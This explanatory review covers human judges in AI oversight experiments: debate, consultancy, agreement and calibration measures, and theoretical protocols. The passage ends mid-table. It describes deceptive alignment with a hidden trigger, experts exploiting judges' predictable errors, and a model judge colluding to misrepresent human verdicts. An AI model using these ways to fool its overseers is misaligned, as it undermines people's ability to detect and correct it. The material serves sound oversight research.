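# How consistently human judges apply acceptability criteria in AI oversight experiments

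## How acceptance judgments are set up and measured

In AI oversight experiments, a person judges the claims of an expert who knows more than they do, and researchers measure how often the person is right. The expert may be a language model or a person standing in for one. The results matter because developers already train AI systems on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this process trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

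Researchers use the term scalable oversight for procedures that use an AI system's own abilities to help weaker judges supervise it accurately. They cannot test these procedures directly on questions beyond human reach, because nobody could check the verdicts. Instead, they use questions whose answers they already know and create the gap in knowledge themselves, most often by letting the expert read a text that the judge cannot see. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) argued that future systems will also reason better than their judges, and added mathematics, logic and science questions where the gap came only from the judge being a weaker model. All their judges were language models, so their accuracy figures do not measure human performance, but their definitions of the set-ups also apply to experiments with human judges.

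### The experimental set-ups

Suppose a judge who has not read a 6,000-word science-fiction story is given a question about why its captain turns her ship back. Answer A is that the ship is short of fuel. Answer B, which the text supports, is that she has realised the distress call was a fake.

In debate, two experts who have read the story argue for opposite answers, and the judge decides between them. Each expert may quote from the story, and the software marks the quotations as genuine. Michael and colleagues allowed 750 characters per speech, including up to 250 of quotation, and let the judge ask questions and choose when to stop. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. For example, the expert defending A can quote a line about the fuel gauge, but the opponent can answer with the scene in which the captain recognises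 the recording.

In consultancy, one expert, the consultant, argues for an answer without an opponent. The judge questions the consultant and then decides whether to believe them. A coin toss determines which answer the consultant defends, so about half of consultants argue for something false. If the consultant is assigned answer A, the judge may never hear about the recording.

The coin toss makes the consultant wrong half the time, which Michael and colleagues meant as a worst case of RLHF. One of the debate researchers gave a second reason in a reply to Roger's 2024 essay *Open consultancy*. If the consultant is right 90% of the time, the judge can score 90% by agreeing with everything, which makes it hard to tell whether the supervision added any information.

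Roger's essay proposed open consultancy, in which the expert chooses its own side instead of having it assigned by a coin flip. The judge states how likely the chosen answer is to be correct, and that probability becomes the expert's reward in training. Even an expert with bad intentions then does best by arguing for the truth, provided the truth is easier to argue for. Kenton and colleagues did no such training and used the term more loosely, for consultancies in which the assigned answer happened to match the one the model would have given if asked directly. Results for "open consultancy" can therefore come from experts with different incentives.

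In assisted evaluation, a model helps the judge assess an answer. It can offer a critique ("this ignores the scene on the bridge"), a conversation, or a list of things to check. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) showed people an answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and gave half of them research questions written by the same model. Everyone then spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence online. The set-up overlaps with open consultancy, because the judge starts from an answer the model chose.

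Most studies also include a judge with no help, to show how much the expert helps. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) calls this judge "naive". Some studies add a judge who can read the whole text, which gives a rough upper limit.

### Criterion, fact and verdict

The acceptability criterion is the stated rule for what counts as an acceptable answer, here "correct according to the text". (In theoretical work, the property to be checked is called the acceptability predicate.) Whether answer B meets the criterion depends on the story, not on the verdict, which is the judge's decision to accept or reject the answer. Accepting an answer that fails the criterion is a false acceptance, and rejecting one that meets it is a false rejection.

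Researchers cannot directly observe which answer is correct, so they score verdicts against an answer key, and accuracy is the share of verdicts that match it. Keys contain mistakes. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters, who had read the stories, to rate the answer marked correct on a five-point scale. The debaters called it arguable in 10% of cases and probably or definitely incorrect in another 3%. Counting each arguable case as half right, the researchers estimated that a judge could expect an accuracy of at most about 92.5%. They added that the true ceiling might be higher, because a debater can often guess which answer the question writer had in mind.

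Faulty questions also affect the criterion. Judges were told to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct, which is the same as the answer the text supports when the question is sound. But if the writer marked an answer that the text contradicts, a shrewd judge should choose that answer, and it will be scored as correct.

### Choosing between two answers and accepting one

In most debate studies, judges choose which of two answers is right. A judge who chooses wrongly accepts a bad answer and rejects a good one at once, so the study yields one error rate. An overseer more often has a single answer and must decide whether to accept it.

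Consultancy comes closer to acceptance because it separates the two errors. Believing a consultant who argues for the wrong answer is a false acceptance, and disbelieving one who argues for the correct answer is a false rejection. In the human consultancies that Michael and colleagues ran, judges accepted dishonest consultants' answers 40% of the time, which overall accuracy would not have shown. But these judges saw both candidate answers, exactly one of which was correct according to the key, so a judge who found one implausible could infer the other. An overseer who sees only one answer has no guarantee that any available answer is good.

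A commenter on Roger's essay used the square root of 3 to illustrate the difference between judging arguments separately and judging a debate. A capable system could write a plausible argument that the number is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who hears each argument alone may accept both. In a debate, the judge has to choose, and can do so largely by comparing the two arguments. Roger accepted that debate will probably do better with very capable systems, but held that only experiments can show on which tasks the comparison starts to matter.

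Accuracy also misleads when experts choose which answer to defend. In the hidden-text tasks of Kenton and colleagues, the open consultant chose the correct answer 88% of the time. A judge who always accepted the consultant's answer would have been 88% accurate despite a false acceptance rate of 100%.

### Agreement and kappa

Where no answer key exists, researchers often give the same items to several judges and report inter-rater agreement, the share of items on which the verdicts match. Suppose two judges assess 100 answers:

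| | Second judge accepts | Second judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First judge accepts | 80 | 8 |
| First judge rejects | 7 | 5 |

They agree on 85 answers. But the first judge accepts 88 of the 100 and the second accepts 87, and two people who accept that freely will agree often even if neither reads the answers. By chance alone they would both accept 0.88 × 0.87, or 76.6%, and both reject 0.12 × 0.13, or 1.6%, which makes 78.1% expected agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the judges fill:

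$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}} = \frac{0.850 - 0.781}{1 - 0.781} \approx 0.31$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. The low value reflects the judges' disagreement over rejections. In the table, they agreed on only five of the 20 answers that at least one of them rejected. This disagreement matters most if the purpose is to catch bad answers.

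Kappa also depends on the mix of verdicts. If the judges had agreed on accepting 43 answers and rejecting 42, with the same 15 disagreements, agreement would still be 85% but kappa would be 0.70. A kappa from a set of mostly good answers is therefore hard to compare with one from a balanced set, and readers need the raw table, or at least the acceptance rates, to interpret either.

### Calibration

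In many experiments, judges give a probability instead of just choosing an answer. Recchia and colleagues counted a verdict as correct if the judge assigned the right answer a probability above 50%, and as half correct at exactly 50%. A judge who was 51% sure of the right answer therefore scored the same as one who was 99% sure. Measuring calibration recovers some of the information this scoring loses. A well-calibrated judge is right about 70% of the time when they say "70%".

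Judges need a reason to report their real confidence. Michael and colleagues scored them by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who is really 70% sure of B and says so can expect a score of about −0.88, leaving rounds aside. The same judge claiming 90% can expect −1.10, because the rare heavy loss outweighs the small gains. Honesty is the best policy under this rule, which is what statisticians mean by a proper scoring rule. (The judges' pay did not depend on the score. They competed on a leaderboard.)

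The researchers then grouped the final verdicts into ten-point bands of stated confidence, measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of verdicts in its band. This expected calibration error was 0.11 for human debate and 0.17 for human consultancy, where 0 is perfect. Much of the miscalibration was at the top of the scale. Debate judges who claimed at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. An overseer who accepts answers only when "95% sure" would be relying on verdicts in this range.

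Some studies report Brier scores, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome. The longer version of the Recchia paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), uses them as its calibration measure. A judge can get a poor Brier score by being badly calibrated or by not knowing the answer and accurately reporting that uncertainty, so the score does not measure calibration alone.

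### Signal detection theory

Two judges can be equally good at telling acceptable answers from unacceptable ones and still reach different verdicts because one demands more evidence. Signal detection theory separates this ability from strictness. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who have to catch inaccurate or unfair outputs.

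The theory represents the evidence each answer gives the judge as a single score. The judge accepts the answer when its score passes a threshold. Suppose unacceptable answers score 0 on average and acceptable ones 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Two judges see the same score for every answer, but the lenient judge accepts anything above 0.5, while the strict judge accepts only answers above 1.5.

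| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance (share of unacceptable answers) | 31% | 7% |
| False rejection (share of acceptable answers) | 7% | 31% |
| Accuracy when half the answers are acceptable | 81% | 81% |
| Accuracy when 90% of the answers are acceptable | 91% | 72% |

With equal numbers of good and bad answers, both judges are 81% accurate, but the lenient judge accepts more than four times as many bad answers as the other. They disagree on every answer that scores between 0.5 and 1.5, which is 24% of them. Their kappa is about 0.54, even though they have the same evidence and are equally skilled. When most answers are acceptable, the lenient judge is much more accurate than the other, although neither judge has changed.

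Two quantities describe each judge. *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, a paper of October 2026 whose full title is *Sensitivity or Criterion? Measuring and Moving When Language Models Act*, gives the standard formulas:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

Here *H* is the share of acceptable answers that the judge accepts, *F* is the false acceptance rate, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the acceptable and unacceptable groups of answers as the judge sees them, and *c* is the position of the judge's threshold relative to the midpoint between those groups. Both judges have a *d′* of 2, but *c* is −0.5 for the lenient judge and +0.5 for the strict one. Textbooks call *c* the "criterion", which is different from the acceptability criterion. The two judges here apply the same acceptability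 criterion and differ only in how much evidence they want before they say an answer satisfies it.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a shift of this kind in model judges. Five language models accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's stated requirements. The judges could always see a customer review that exposed the fault. The researchers varied the description of the checks supposedly behind each recommendation, and whether each review was labelled with its restaurant's name. When the reviews had no labels, pooled accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 as the description grew more elaborate. The judges still caught practically every bad recommendation, but their false rejection rate rose from 39% to 60%. (The paper calls false rejections "false alarms" because it treats rejection as the signal.) Sensitivity did not fall (2.4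 before, 2.7 after), but because the judges missed almost no bad recommendations, those estimates depend heavily on a statistical correction for extreme rates. Two of the five models changed little, and no person judged the same items, so the result shows that accuracy can conceal such a shift, but not that people respond in the same way.

Poor accuracy caused by low sensitivity calls for a better judge or better evidence, while a misplaced threshold calls for different instructions. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. By Chen and colleagues' figures, the stricter behaviour is worthwhile only if missing a bad recommendation is about fifteen times as harmful as rejecting a good one.

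Signal detection theory also gives a rough estimate of how much more accurate judges are when they choose between two answers, as in debate, than when they accept or reject one. With a *d′* of 2 and equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable answers, a judge of single answers is 84% accurate at the best possible threshold. If the same judge sees one acceptable and one unacceptable answer side by side and picks whichever scores higher, accuracy rises to 92%, because the threshold no longer matters. The calculation assumes that the two scores vary independently and that pairing the answers leaves the evidence unchanged, whereas a real debate is designed to change the evidence. Still, 92% accuracy at choosing between two answers would be poor grounds for expecting the same accuracy at accepting or rejecting one.

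### Random and systematic error

Random error varies independently from judge to judge. For example, one judge might skim a paragraph and another might misread a name. Adding judges reduces the effect of these errors. If three judges are each right 81% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 91% of the time.

Voting does not remove systematic error, which is error that judges share or that someone could predict. If all three judges find the fuel shortage the more natural reason to turn a ship back, they will all choose it even though the text gives a different reason. Recchia and colleagues observed a shared error like this. After researching GPT-4's answers online, their participants on average became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. An expert who knows of such a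 tendency can also exploit it, which they can't do with a judge's random errors.

The lenient and strict judges illustrate both kinds of problem that an agreement rate can miss. Their disagreements are entirely predictable because the lenient judge accepts every answer the strict one does, plus some that the strict one rejects. They agree on 76% of answers, but that includes 7% of all answers on which both are wrong because the evidence was misleading. Adding a third judge with the same evidence would not correct those errors.

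The number of disagreements between two judges is the minimum number of mistakes they made between them, because when they give opposite verdicts on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. The pair who disagreed on 15 answers out of 100 must have made at least 15 mistakes, so at least one of them has an error rate of 7.5% or more. Their agreement doesn't show how many more mistakes they made, since the 80 answers they both accepted could all be bad.

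## What theoretical proposals assume about the judge

Experiments measure how often judges make mistakes, whereas theoretical proposals for AI oversight make an assumption about the judge and prove what a procedure could achieve if that assumption held. Some assume the judge never errs, and others assume only that the error rate stays below a stated limit. Depending on the proposal, the judge may have to assess an entire AI model, an answer, or one small step in an argument.

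### Acceptability verification

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed acceptability verification as a way to prevent deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Searching for deception directly is difficult because a deceptive model would try to hide it, and an honest one could become deceptive with more training. Hubinger suggested checking instead for a property that rules deception out. His usual example was myopia, which roughly means that a model cares only about its immediate output and doesn't plan beyond it.

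The proposal uses three predicates, each of which is either true or false of a model $M$:

- $S(M)$: the model is not catastrophic (for example, it is not deceptive).
- $A(M)$: the model is acceptable (for example, it is myopic).
- $O_A(M)$: the overseer thinks the model is acceptable.

The overseer could be a team of engineers with tools for examining a model's internals, or people with AI assistance. $A$ is the fact and $O_A$ is the overseer's verdict, so the overseer can be wrong about a model just as a judge can be wrong about an answer.

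Hubinger wanted two conditions to hold for every possible model:

$$A(M) \rightarrow S(M) \qquad\qquad S(M) \wedge O_A(M) \rightarrow A(M)$$

The first is the basic acceptability condition: every acceptable model is non-catastrophic. It depends only on the choice of property, and not on anyone's ability to check it. The second is the basic oversight condition: if a model is not catastrophic and the overseer accepts it, then it really is acceptable. Together they treat the possible cases as follows:

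| Catastrophic? | Acceptable? | Overseer accepts? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Allowed (correct acceptance) |
| No | Yes | No | Allowed (false rejection) |
| No | No | No | Allowed (correct rejection) |
| No | No | Yes | Forbidden (false acceptance) |
| Yes | No | No | Allowed (correct rejection) |
| Yes | No | Yes | Allowed (false acceptance) |
| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | Forbidden (the property fails to rule out catastrophe) |

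The conditions forbid the overseer from accepting a harmless model that isn't myopic, but allow them to accept a deceptive one. Hubinger wanted training to avoid deceptive models altogether, so that safety would not depend on an overseer whom no deceptive model could fool.

Three more conditions are meant to keep training from reaching a catastrophic model. Training has to start from a non-catastrophic model. It must not be able to jump in a single step from an acceptable model that the overseer accepts to a catastrophic one, so it would first have to pass through a buffer of harmless models that the overseer rejects. And every training step inside the buffer has to lead away from the catastrophic models. The oversight condition forbids the overseer from accepting a harmless but non-myopic model because nothing would then push training back. Hubinger added that overseers may be unable to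 check a model after every step, in which case the buffer would have to be several steps wide.

An overseer who rejected every model would satisfy the oversight condition. To rule this out, Hubinger also required that the best model the overseer accepts perform nearly as well as the best non-catastrophic model, and that the checks not make training much harder. False rejections therefore reduce performance, while false acceptances invalidate the safety argument.

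The oversight condition must hold for every model, so a single exception violates it. It also concerns verdicts on models, whereas judges in debate and consultancy experiments assess single answers. A verdict that a model is myopic covers everything the model might do, including in untested situations. Someone who is good at spotting wrong answers about a story may not know how to recognise myopia, and there is no answer key for scoring their verdicts on it.

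### Relaxed adversarial training

Hubinger had earlier described a way to use judgments of acceptability during training, based on an idea of Paul Christiano's. In adversarial training, a second system, the adversary, searches for inputs that make a model behave unacceptably, and training penalises the model for that behaviour. But some dangerous inputs are impossible to produce in advance. For example, a deceptive model might behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, an enormous number that cryptographers published as a challenge. If nobody can factor the number yet, the adversary can't write that input.

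Relaxed adversarial training only asks the adversary to describe such a situation ("the input contains the factors of RSA-2048"). The overseer then estimates two probabilities, and their product is the penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = P(\text{situation arises}) \times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour} \mid \text{situation arises})$$

Hubinger gave the overseer's role to an amplified version of the model itself, meaning the model with extra resources. The overseer has to be well calibrated, because an estimate ten times too low makes the penalty ten times too small. "Acceptable" is also a less demanding standard here than in most experiments. Making an honest mistake and failing to do anything interesting both count as acceptable, whereas an honest mistake about the captain's story fails the criterion "correct according to the text".

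Hubinger also calculated how much reassurance a clean training record provides against a model that misbehaves at random. Suppose a model acts acceptably in all $n$ training steps, every step carries the same risk, and all values of that risk were equally likely beforehand. The probability of at least one unacceptable action in $m$ further steps is then

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

If the overseer notices no unacceptable actions in 10,000 training steps, the risk of one occurring in 100 steps of use is about 1%. This assumes that the overseer would have noticed every unacceptable action during training. If the overseer would have noticed only half of them, the risk is about 2%.

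A commenter objected that training against the predicate rewards a model for appearing acceptable, which could hide its faults from the overseer instead of removing them. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the predicate only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, he argued, the danger is that training overfits to the overseer's judgments, not that the model is actively trying to fool anyone. He thought overfitting was a solvable problem and hoped that an easily checked property such as myopia would help.

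The reply rules out a hostile model but not the selection effect. Training favours whatever the overseer approves of, and a harmless model that passes by mistake scores as well as one that deserves to pass. An overseer who wrongly accepts one in a thousand models from a fixed collection could therefore do much worse on models produced by training. A useful test would have to include models trained against the same overseer.

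### The original debate proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) hoped that a person could settle a complicated question by judging only the point on which two debaters finally disagree. To analyse this mathematically, they replaced the human judge with an algorithm that labels any statement true or false. The algorithm has to run in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the statement's length.

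One example is counting the prime numbers up to some large limit. Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some sums and whether that number is prime, without counting the primes.

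With perfect debaters and a suitable judge, this kind of debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. The same kind of judge checking a single expert's answer could handle only problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once found.

The proof needs the judge to be right at every step. For numbers of up to 64 bits, the range has to be halved about 64 times, so a judge who got 1% of the sums wrong would make at least one mistake in 47% of such debates. The theorem also allows its user to choose a judge that suits the problem, whereas an experiment has to work with the abilities its human judges have. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results analogies and wrote that whether debate works with people is an empirical question. Irving and Askell suggested in 2019 that debate helps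 only if judges reach some minimum level of ability, an idea that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also discusses. The theorem cannot show where that level is, because it assumes a judge that makes no mistakes.

### Judges who disagree

People often give different answers to the same question. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) allows for this by modelling human judgment as a stochastic oracle. An oracle is a black box that answers a question in one step. A stochastic oracle returns "yes" to a given question with some fixed probability, independently each time, much as if each answer came from a rater drawn at random from a large pool. An algorithm runs the debate and occasionally queries this oracle.

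One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan is to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, which is a matter of judgment. One debater, A, excludes a study and predicts that three quarters of raters would call it flawed. If the other debater, B, objects, human raters judge the study. A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

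In this model, the correct result is whatever the full plan would produce with the raters' answers, so disagreement among raters is not an error. The raters don't have to be right in any independent sense either, so a misconception shared by most of them becomes part of the standard. If 75% of them mistakenly see a flaw in a sound study, the debater who predicts 75% wins.

The model does assume that small changes in the raters' answers have limited effects on the final result. The paper expresses this as a Lipschitz condition. Let $M$ be the plan, and let $\mathcal{O}$ and $\mathcal{O}'$ be two oracles, such as two groups of raters. $M$ is $K$-Lipschitz at $\mathcal{O}$ if, for every $\mathcal{O}'$,

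$$\sup_x \big|\Pr[M^{\mathcal{O}}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{\mathcal{O}'}(x)=1]\big| < K \cdot \sup_z \big|\Pr[\mathcal{O}(z)=1]-\Pr[\mathcal{O}'(z)=1]\big|$$

The left side is the largest change in the probability that the plan's final answer is "yes", and the right side is $K$ times the largest change in the answer to any one question. Suppose a plan asks 100 questions and accepts a claim only if every answer is "yes". If each "yes" becomes 99% likely instead of certain, the chance of acceptance falls from 100% to 37%. This plan has a $K$ of about 100. A plan that picks one of the 100 questions at random and returns its answer has a $K$ of about 1, so the same change lowers its chance of acceptance by one percentage point.

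The number of human answers needed grows with $K^2$, but does not depend on the length of the plan if $K$ stays fixed. That number can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol and a $K$ of 1, the verifier would collect about 20 million answers to settle one disputed step, because it has to detect an error of 1/600 in the predicted probability. (A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.)

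Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that human judgment is fallible in ways that randomness doesn't capture. They left open whether debate could work if the oracle gave wrong answers to some questions. They also assumed that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, and asked whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

### Prover-estimator debate

Splitting a problem into smaller claims can help a dishonest debater. Suppose Alice breaks an argument into ten claims, one of which is false. Both debaters may know there is a mistake but be unable to find it. In the prime-counting style of debate, Bob has to pick the false claim, and if he guesses wrong, Alice's bad argument survives. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

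*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's role. Alice, the prover, still breaks the problem into claims, but Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true. If he doesn't know which of the ten claims is false, he can give each one a 90% chance of being true. Alice then has to choose a claim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She can't find the false claim either, so she will probably choose a true one, for which Bob is off by only ten percentage points. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains little. The debate continues within the claim she chose, and a human answers a question only in the last round.

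The protocol works for honest arguments that are stable. If every claim in a step has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the step's conclusion changes must be at most $\rho$%, even if the errors are correlated, where $\rho$ is the stability parameter. An argument that needs all ten of its claims to be true has a $\rho$ of 10, because the errors might never coincide, and their chances could then add up to 10%. The paper gives the example of a conclusion supported by two thirds of the studies on a drug. A quarter of the supporting studies (one sixth of all the studies) would have to change sides to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4.

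Alice can lose with a correct argument if it is unstable, so the protocol may reject true claims. Its protection against false claims does not need stability. (In an earlier version of the paper, a mistake in the definition of stability invalidated the main theorem. Three of the authors found the mistake, and the July 2026 version corrects it.)

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argued that stability is a natural requirement when human judgments are imprecise, since people should be suspicious of arguments that depend on many uncertain claims being exactly right. But their theorem models the human judge as an oracle, a fixed function that gives each question one answer, which is correct by definition. All the uncertainty is in the estimates made by Bob, the estimator. The theorem therefore holds even if Bob cannot locate a flaw, but it does not cover a judge who gives the wrong answer in the last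 round.

### How much the judge has to read

Human time is scarce, so a practical debate should need few judgments. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits that a verifier has to read to decide a debate correctly. The bits can come from the debaters' messages or from the original input.

Suppose a computation consists of a million elementary operations. Alice writes down the result of each one, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The verifier reads about 20 bits to find out which operation Bob chose. It then reads three more bits, Alice's result for that operation and its two inputs, and checks whether the result follows from the inputs. This takes about 23 bits in total, and doubling the length of the computation would add only one more. The paper shows that a number of queries proportional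 to the logarithm of the input's length is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide.

Twenty of the 23 bits give the location to check, which a person could read at a glance as a line number, so the bits are not 23 separate human judgments. The calculation also assumes that the verifier reads each bit correctly. A verifier who misread 1% of them would make at least one mistake in about 21% of such debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues considered verifiers that choose their queries at random and may be wrong up to a third of the time, but those errors come from sampling, not misreading. They listed the burden of consulting people about values as an open problem.

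Theoretical proposals still commonly assume an exact judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026), for example, represents human judgment as a function that gives each question a fixed yes-or-no answer. Its goal is to find protocols that use this function sparingly.

### A judge who is wrong on a small share of questions

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed an assumption that allows people to be systematically wrong. He called it claim G. If $H$ is the human judge and $\mu$ is a probability distribution over questions, then

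$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}(H \text{ is wrong on } x) \le \varepsilon$$

Irving assumed that the judge is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the questions, and that nobody knows which ones. He hoped to deal with known weaknesses separately. He also allowed human answers to vary from one occasion to the next, so an experimenter would first have to decide when a judge counts as "wrong" on a question. One option is to use the answer that most people give.

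The protocol lets Bob, who argues that a statement is false, overrule the human judge on some questions. He chooses a rule that identifies these questions, which may make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the distribution. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. Bob will choose the questions that hurt Alice most, so she can win only if her argument would survive errors in any set of questions of that size.

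For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. If Alice's argument depends on one answer, he changes it and wins. If it depends on the majority of 25 answers, all of which favour her, he loses because he would have to change 13. The protocol therefore protects against accepting false statements, but in doing so it rejects true statements whose only supporting arguments are fragile. This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving was unsure how much of it would hold for realistic ones.

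Bob's rule has to cover every possible question, so it is far too long to write down. Irving suggested freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he would overrule the judge on a particular question. He returns to his original state after each answer. The organisers can also ask him about a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't overrule the judge too often. But Cliff would have to work out much of his strategy before the debate, which could be very hard.

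### Natural and induced questions

Claim G means little until someone specifies the distribution $\mu$. Irving distinguished a natural distribution, which might contain the questions that people normally receive, from the induced distribution, which contains the questions that reach the judge after the debaters have trained to win.

A judge's error rate on natural questions can be very different from their error rate on the questions that come up at the end of debates. Suppose a judge is wrong on 1% of natural questions. If trained debaters steer their arguments towards questions the judge gets wrong, 40% of the questions at the end of their debates might come from that 1%, and the judge would be wrong at least 40% of the time. The judge would still be right on 99% of natural questions, but that would no longer make the debate safe.

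Researchers can always sample the induced distribution by running the trained debaters, whereas they may not know the natural distribution. But the induced questions don't exist until the debaters are trained, and further training can change them, so an error rate measured in advance with untrained or human debaters might not apply. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges were wrong 16% of the time on questions about stories.

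Showing that $\varepsilon$ is small also takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a judge is wrong on no more than 1% of questions, researchers would need the judge to answer about 300 independently drawn questions without a mistake, and they would need to know the right answer to each.

### The dispute over measuring epsilon

Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, asked how anyone could choose $\varepsilon$. Irving had said that experiments should be able to verify assumptions about people. But many of the most important questions have no known correct answers to compare with people's answers.

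In the first of two replies, Irving said that people can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as a larger team with more expertise and more time. If researchers also know the distribution of questions, which he conceded is hard, they can compare ordinary verdicts with the better-resourced ones and learn something about $\varepsilon$. The comparison would miss any mistakes that the experts share with the ordinary judges, so the estimate could be too low by an unknown amount.

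Irving's second reply was to set $\varepsilon$ as high as possible while still letting the system do its task. A higher value gives Bob more power to overrule the judge, which makes the system safer but less useful. Developers could raise it until the system stops making progress, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing". Developers would get as much protection as the task allows, but they still wouldn't know whether the judge's real error rate was below $\varepsilon$.

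Wei Dai also doubted that many important questions have arguments robust enough for the protocol. He imagined a debate about whether a computer program ever stops running, with an oracle that can answer this for any program. The answers relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of the oracle's possible answers. If Bob can choose which answers to overrule after seeing the question, he can reject all the relevant ones, and Alice loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. Irving's reply did not address this example.

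Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that a single number is too simple a description of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or facing a difficult task. Many of those mistakes are more or less random, but manipulation can push people towards a particular wrong answer.

### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Developers would train the agent through debate to give correct answers, and continue training it while it is in use. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could make the full argument with existing techniques.

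One of the main assumptions is good human input, meaning that the judgments used in training reward correct answers reliably enough on the relevant questions. Human verdicts would be too expensive to collect for every debate, so a model judge would imitate them. This divides the assumption into two parts:

- People's systematic error, compared with the truth, stays below some limit.
- The model judge's systematic error, compared with people's verdicts, stays below some limit.

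These errors can add up. If people are systematically wrong on 3% of questions and the model judge departs from their verdicts on another 2%, the training signal could be wrong on 5%. Buhl and colleagues set no limit on random errors because they expected these to cancel out during training.

To support the first part, the authors suggested running trial debates. In subjects such as mathematics, researchers could compare human verdicts with known answers, but people might do worse in subjects where no such check exists. In those subjects, researchers could look for known biases but would miss unknown ones. The authors also did not know what level of systematic error would be low enough. For the second part, they worried most that the model judge might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. They proposed testing whether the judge was capable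 of this. They expected good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish.

In the safety case, $\varepsilon$ is the share of cases in which the trained agent makes a mistake, whereas Irving's $\varepsilon$ refers to the judge. The agent's error rate matters because Buhl and colleagues assumed that each mistake could be as harmful as possible. An agent that takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 1% will make about ten mistakes, so the setting is safe only if serious sabotage would take considerably more than ten harmful actions. To infer the agent's error rate from a measured error rate for judges, developers would also have to show that training had worked and that the debate rewarded correct answers.

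### Error bounds for each check

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, include the person's mistakes in their mathematical model. A single language model, with no opponent, makes a claim, such as that a conference schedule contains no conflicts, and a person checks parts of it. Zhang and colleagues point out that formal work on debate treats human judgments as defining what is correct, whereas in their own mathematical model the claim is true or false whatever the person thinks.

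Each check, or round, has two error bounds. The false-pass bound, $q$, is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. If a schedule has to meet ten requirements and the person checks one at random, a schedule that breaks one of them passes with a probability of 90%, so $q$ is 0.9. The execution bound, $c$, is the lowest probability that the person carries out the check correctly. In the worst case, every check that the person gets wrong results in a pass. The probability that a false claim passes is then at most

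$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1-q)$$

A running score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by $1/\bar{q}$. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the highest tolerable probability of accepting a false claim, and rejects it if any check fails. Zhang and colleagues proved that, if both bounds are correct, the probability of accepting a false claim is at most $\delta$ however the model adapts its answers.

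Human mistakes have a much larger effect on true claims. A true claim has to pass every check, and each one gives the person another chance to reject it by mistake. If the model always responds adequately and $\delta$ is 5%, the formulas give these results:

| Chance that a correct check exposes a false claim | Execution bound $c$ | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
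| 50% | 0.99 | 5 | 95% |
| 50% | 0.90 | 6 | 53% |
| 10% | 0.99 | 29 | 75% |
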